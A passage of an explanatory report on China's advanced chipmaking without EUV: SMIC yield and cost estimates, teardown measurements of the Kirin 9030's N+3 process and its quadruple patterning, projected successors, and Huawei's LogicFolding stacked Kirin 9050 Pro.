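| Sam Wang | mid-2025 | yield of 46–25%, depending on the chip | yield of 36–15%, depending on the chip |
| TD Cowen | mid-2025 | yield of 60–70%, up from under 40% in late 2023 | yield below 20% on a pilot line |

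The *Financial Times* gave its yield figure for 7nm, but others later gave the same fraction for 5nm. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) put SMIC's 5nm yield at a third of TSMC's and its wafer cost at up to 50% more. It cited Wccftech, which credited data from Kiwoom Securities, a South Korean broker. Kiwoom may have made its own estimate, but the numbers are suspiciously close to the earlier ones. TrendForce has also described the yield as 33%, which is a different claim. If TSMC's yield were 80%, a third of it would be about 27%.

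The estimates for early 7nm production roughly agree. Evertiq (2024) gave 90% as the industry norm, and a third of that is 30%, which fits TD Cowen's figure of less than 40% at launch. By mid-2025, however, TD Cowen's estimate had roughly doubled, so the *Financial Times* figure was probably out of date. Wang's estimate was much lower than TD Cowen's later one, at 46% even for a phone processor. Wang calculated achievable yields from assumptions that LaPedus does not list, while TD Cowen relied on its contacts in the supply chain.

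The 5nm estimates are even less reliable. TD Cowen's figure is for a process it called "5.5nm" on a test line, where low yields are normal because engineers are still changing the process. SMIC has since put its N+3 process into production. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis concluded that N+3 had about the same logic density as TSMC's N6, a 7nm-class process that uses some EUV, but was less mature and more expensive because it needed much more DUV multi-patterning. Experts interviewed that October for *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) thought that cost, yield and chip size made further progress unlikely to be profitable.

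### The cost of a working chip

A factory pays for the whole wafer but can sell only the chips that work. For chips of equal size, the comparison with TSMC is

relative cost per good chip = relative wafer cost / relative yield

If SMIC's wafers cost 45% more than TSMC's and yield a third as many good chips, each good chip would cost 1.45 / (1/3), or about 4.4 times as much. The low yield matters more than the wafer cost because it alone would triple the cost of each good chip.

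The relative cost of a good chip falls quickly as yields improve. With TD Cowen's 2025 estimate for 7nm yield, taken as 65%, and an industry norm of 90%, the relative yield is 0.72 and a good chip costs about twice as much. For the pilot line, a yield of 20% against 80% at TSMC and a wafer cost 50% higher would make a good chip cost six times as much.

But the *Financial Times* figure of 40 to 50% is a price premium, which may not reflect SMIC's costs. If SMIC charges by the wafer, Huawei pays for the defective chips, and the calculation above gives Huawei's cost relative to TSMC's price. If SMIC charges by the good chip, the price may already include the yield losses, and dividing by the yield would count them twice. In that case, Huawei would pay only 1.45 times TSMC's price, and SMIC or the Chinese government would cover any remaining cost.

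Subsidies make this quite possible. SemiAnalysis judged that China's advanced chip factories would not be economically viable without them, but that the sums were tiny compared with China's past spending on industries such as steel and solar power. Douglas Fuller, an expert on the Chinese chip industry, told the *Financial Times* that 5nm production might happen "if money is no object".

### Why large chips suffer more

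The yields so far take no account of chip size. A simple model assumes that fatal defects fall at random across the wafer and that a single one ruins a chip:

Y = exp(−area × defect density)

Y is the yield, and the defect density is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Under this model, if one chip is six times as large as another, its yield is the smaller chip's yield raised to the sixth power. The table uses illustrative round sizes of 1 cm² for a phone chip and 6 cm² for an AI chip, and treats the estimates above as the phone chip's yields.

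| Yield of the phone chip | Defects per cm² | Yield of the AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (industry norm) | 0.11 | 53% |
| 65% (TD Cowen, SMIC 7nm) | 0.43 | 7.5% |
| 20% (TD Cowen, upper limit for the pilot line) | 1.61 | 0.006% |

A standard 300 mm wafer holds at most 117 of these AI chips. At the lowest defect density in the table, about 62 would work. At the middle density, about nine would work, even though the same process would make phone chips at a tolerable yield.

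The model underestimates yields for large chips. Real defects tend to cluster, so several may land on the same chip and leave others intact. Designers can also include spare circuits, or switch off faulty processor cores and sell the chip as a slower version. Wang's yield estimates fall less steeply with size. For 5nm-class chips, they drop from 36% for a phone processor to 15% for a large AI chip. In the simple model, that drop would mean the AI chip had less than twice the area of the phone chip, but large AI chips are usually several times bigger.

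## What analysts expected and what the Kirin 9030 showed

The yield estimates for SMIC's 5nm-class production all predate December 2025, when an independent laboratory first identified SMIC's N+3 process in a phone chip. Until then, forecasters could rely only on patents, older chips and the companies' own claims.

### Forecasts without a chip

In the Bloomberg report that TechCentral reprinted in March 2024, Dan Hutcheson, vice-chairman of the research firm TechInsights, said quadruple patterning was good enough for 5nm chips. But Hutcheson thought China would still need EUV in the long run, because the technique could "not completely overcome the technical issues". The best commercial chips were then at 3nm, so reaching 5nm would have put China one generation behind instead of two.

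Later that year Tom's Hardware raised the target to 3nm in *Huawei patent reveals 3nm-class process technology plans*. The article gave metal pitches of 30 to 32 nm for 5nm-class processes and about 21 to 24 nm for 3nm. Readers objected that the patent behind the story was several years old and did not mention 3nm or any other node. Quadrupling could produce a 24 nm pitch from printed lines 96 nm apart, which DUV can manage, and SMIC's patent application of October 2024 covers pitches down to 24 nm. But at a 22 nm pitch, a cut in the finished lines could be misplaced by only 5.5 nm, compared with 7 nm at a 28 nm pitch. A 3nm-class process was geometrically possible, but the patent was not evidence that Huawei planned one.

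SiCarrier repeated its 5nm claim in March 2025 at the Semicon China trade fair, where it first showed its products in public. Du Lijun, president of its equipment arm, said that homemade tools could help China make 5nm chips, according to Pan and Goh in *SiCarrier says its tools can help China make advanced chips*. "There might be a path where we can use non-optical technologies," Du said, referring to the company's process equipment. The products on show included etching machines and several kinds of deposition machine, according to TrendForce's *China's SiCarrier Reportedly Eyes DUV Breakthroughs for 5nm, Debuting Products This Week* (2025). These machines carry out most of the steps in SAQP, the method in the patent, but they don't print the core. SiCarrier also claimed to have built lithography machines for 28nm and older processes, but Nikkei's sources were unsure that it could commercialise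 them.

In June 2025, Hutcheson put Huawei's 5nm capability a quarter ahead of a 2023 prediction and calculated that Huawei would catch up with the West by 2031 if it kept up the pace (*The Chip Insider®– Huawei announces 5nm*, 2025). However, Hutcheson asked how equivalent this 5nm was to Western 5nm. Three weeks later, TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) showed that the Kirin X90, a Huawei laptop chip rumoured to be 5nm, was made with the same 7nm process that SMIC had used in 2023.

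### Two laboratories take the Kirin 9030 apart

N+3 appeared in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) calls it a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7nm-class technology, with meaningful density gains but "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3 more favorably, as "approaching 5nm-class technology". The two descriptions can both be true if N+3 lies between the 7nm and 5nm generations.

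In June 2026, SemiAnalysis's new teardown laboratory, STEEL, published detailed measurements of the Kirin 9030 in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). The laboratory examined slices of the chip under an electron microscope. For comparison, it did the same with the Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6.

The table includes the three lowest wiring layers. M0 connects transistors inside a standard cell, M1 runs above it at right angles, and M2 is the first layer that carries signals between cells.

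| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| M0 pitch | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

### How line widths reveal the patterning

The pitch of M0 rules out double patterning, because SMIC would have to print lines 65 nm apart, which is too close for one DUV exposure. With quadruple patterning, the printed lines can be 130 nm apart. For M1 and M2, double patterning needs printed pitches of 76 and 80 nm, which DUV can barely print.

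The wire widths are a second clue. Small errors in the core and the films make some wires slightly wider than others, in a pattern that repeats every two wires after double patterning and every four after quadruple patterning. STEEL Team and colleagues found two groups of widths at M1 and M2 and four at M0, which they summarised as widths alternating between 21.5 and 24 nm. They therefore consider M0 consistent with SAQP, and M1 and M2 with SADP.

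The fin patterning was harder to work out. Neighbouring fins of one transistor are about 32 nm apart, but the larger spacing between the two types of transistor alternates between 78 and 88 nm. Taken alone, the spacing in the processor cores could have come from an unusual printed pattern with two pitches, 110 and 120 nm. But the SRAM has a longer repeating sequence of fins, and a single printed pitch of 128 nm, divided by four, explains both areas.

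SMIC engineers had already described SAQP for fins as widespread in 2022, so the M0 finding is more important. On N+2, the M0 pitch was about 40 nm, which double patterning can achieve. With the Kirin 9030's tighter pitch, the M0 trenches taper more towards the bottom than those of M1 and M2, and they have a thick foot of the barrier material that lines the copper. Some taper is deliberate because it helps copper fill the trench without leaving holes, but the laboratory attributes the amount of taper to the tight pitch and the trench's narrow, deep shape.

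### How much of the density came from cell design

N+3 has 5% more transistors per square millimetre than N6. The gate pitches are equal, so the whole difference comes from N+3's shorter cell (240 / 228 = 1.05). SMIC reduced both the cell height and the gate pitch by 9.5% from N+2, which makes a cell about 18% smaller in area.

Finer M0 wiring helped to shorten the cell, but SMIC used much of the gain to add a wire for connections inside the cell. N+3 has five M0 signal wires between the power lines of each cell, while N+2 and N6 have four. An N+3 cell is seven M0 pitches high, compared with six for N6. With six pitches of 32.5 nm, an N+3 cell would be only 195 nm high, if the transistors and the M2 wiring could also fit.

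Much of the rest came from cell design. Both N+3 and N6 use only two fins per transistor and separate neighbouring cells by the width of a single dummy gate. N+3 also places the gate contact directly over the active part of the transistor, as Intel's 10nm process did, whereas N6 puts it off to the side and needs a taller cell. These choices don't require a finer pitch, but they make a process harder to control.

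By the same density measure, TSMC's N5 process reaches about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, so N+3 is about 18% less dense, which quantifies TechInsights' verdict. Hutcheson's 2024 forecast remains untested because it concerned what the technique could do, and SMIC has not yet shipped anything as dense as N5.

Intel's 18A process shows how misleading it can be to compare processes by a single pitch. Its 36 nm pitch is looser partly because Intel chose cells designed for speed. 18A also delivers power through the back of the wafer, which frees the front for signals, so the wires there need not be so tight. Even with its faster, larger cells, 18A has about 164 million transistors per square millimetre, 44% more than N+3. SMIC's tighter M0 is an expensive way to make up for what SMIC lacks elsewhere.

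N+3 also trails in speed and efficiency. The Kirin's fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, which makes it more than five times as efficient. Part of the gap comes from Huawei's core design, which is also several years behind and roughly matches a 2021 Arm design at the same clock speed. Graphics performance improved much more, rising 70% over the previous Kirin in one benchmark, partly because the chip has 50% more graphics units. Overall, STEEL Team and colleagues place the chip level with Android flagships from three years earlier.

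### Whether SMIC used either patent

The Kirin 9030 is strong evidence that SMIC can sell a phone chip with quadruple-patterned wiring and no EUV, but it doesn't show whose process SMIC used. The alternating widths at M0 would fit SiCarrier's process, in which wires come alternately from strips and filled trenches, but the process in SMIC's own patent application forms wires the same way. Even Huawei's four-mask process could produce wires in four groups of widths, one for each mask.

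The chip also stops short of SiCarrier's reported 28 nm target, since its tightest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm.

A view of the wiring from above would be more informative than a cross-section. If SMIC used SiCarrier's three-mask version, the breaks in the wires should fall on a diagonal grid. Huawei's process would allow missing wires and more varied widths. A count of the masks for M0 would also help, since SiCarrier's process needs three to five and Huawei's up to eight. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, available to subscribers, reconstructs the complete mask set. But even a perfect match would not prove that SMIC took the method from either company, because most of the steps are older than both patents.

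### The next step without EUV

SemiAnalysis has sketched a possible successor, N+4. SMIC would go back to four M0 signal wires per cell, reducing the cell height to 198 nm, and would tighten the gate pitch to 54 nm. The projected density follows from the smaller cell:

113.4 × (228 / 198) × (57 / 54) ≈ 137.8 million transistors per mm²

That would match TSMC's N5, which entered production in 2020. To connect the smaller cells, SMIC would have to reduce the M2 pitch to about 35 nm, which is too fine for double patterning. If SMIC keeps three M1 wires for every two gates, M1 would need a 36 nm pitch and probably SAQP as well. SMIC could instead use one M1 wire per gate at an easier 54 nm pitch, but that would leave less room for connections. The number of quadruple-patterned wiring layers would rise from one to two or three. STEEL Team and colleagues consider each change plausible but expect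 the combination to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3. The density figure assumes that all the changes work and includes no estimate of yield.

They also outline an N+5 at 163.6 million, which would move power wiring to the back of the wafer. SMIC could then relax M0 to about 34 nm, but it would have to learn to thin wafers and align features on both sides.

Large chips are harder to make than phone processors. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 will not be viable for them, because the limits of DUV and the newness of the process will lead to low yields, but that China may continue anyway out of national pride. SemiAnalysis gives more weight to strategy. It reports that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction, and argues that domestic chips can matter for running AI models even if they don't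 match TSMC's. The two firms disagree mostly about what would count as success. A state that wants AI chips at any price can accept yields that no commercial customer would pay for, though it would still get few working chips from each wafer.

### Stacking instead of shrinking

In May 2026 Huawei announced LogicFolding, another way to fit more transistors into a phone. It stacks two pieces of silicon, or dies, and joins their wiring face to face. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), a Bloomberg report, mentions the company's SAQP patents and says it is unclear whether this unconventional path can reach the cutting edge. The first mass-produced chip of this kind, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appeared in a folding phone on 7 September, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026).

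The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut open a Kirin 9050 Pro. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper die, which does the computing, was made on the N+3 process and the lower die on the older N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. If so, the computing die still depends on quadruple patterning, and stacking has not replaced it.

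It is unclear how much logic Huawei really stacks. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes the lower die as mostly cache (fast memory) and input/output circuits. That resembles AMD's established practice of bonding extra cache to a processor. But Bùi points out that Huawei's connections are much denser than AMD's and that each major block spans both dies, with a core's caches directly beneath the circuits that use them. Shorter wires reduce delay and let the chip run at a lower voltage. Huawei claims that its fastest processor core uses 41% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's at equal performance.

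Huawei claims a density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). These figures are not comparable with SemiAnalysis's 113.4 million, which is calculated from a standard mix of two circuits. Huawei also divides the transistor count by the area the chip covers, not by the area of silicon in it. The chip stacks two dies of about 121 mm² each, so it contains twice as much silicon as the area it covers. Per square millimetre of silicon, the density is 119 million, lower than in the unstacked chip. Huawei has to pay for both dies and for bonding them. Analysts at Bernstein called the chip an underestimated breakthrough but named yield and heat as continuing problems.

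Other companies can stack dies too, and their dies are denser even before stacking. Huawei's roadmap reaches 295 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031. Counting the same way, STEEL Team and colleagues calculate a theoretical 460 million for AMD's MI450X, a 2026 AI chip.

Huawei does not present stacking as a substitute for EUV. Richard Yu, who chairs its consumer business, told foreign journalists on 29 September that EUV machines were key to advanced chips, and that China was developing them but still relied on DUV. He described LogicFolding as a way to improve chips while access to some technologies is restricted, according to *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026), IT之家's report on the summary Huawei published in October. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) notes that there is still no timetable for China's EUV machines.

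In March 2025 TrendForce relayed a bolder rumour that a Chinese EUV machine would begin trial production that summer and enter mass manufacturing in 2026. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that China's prototype had yet to produce a chip by August 2026. Chinese companies were also aiming to build only five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.
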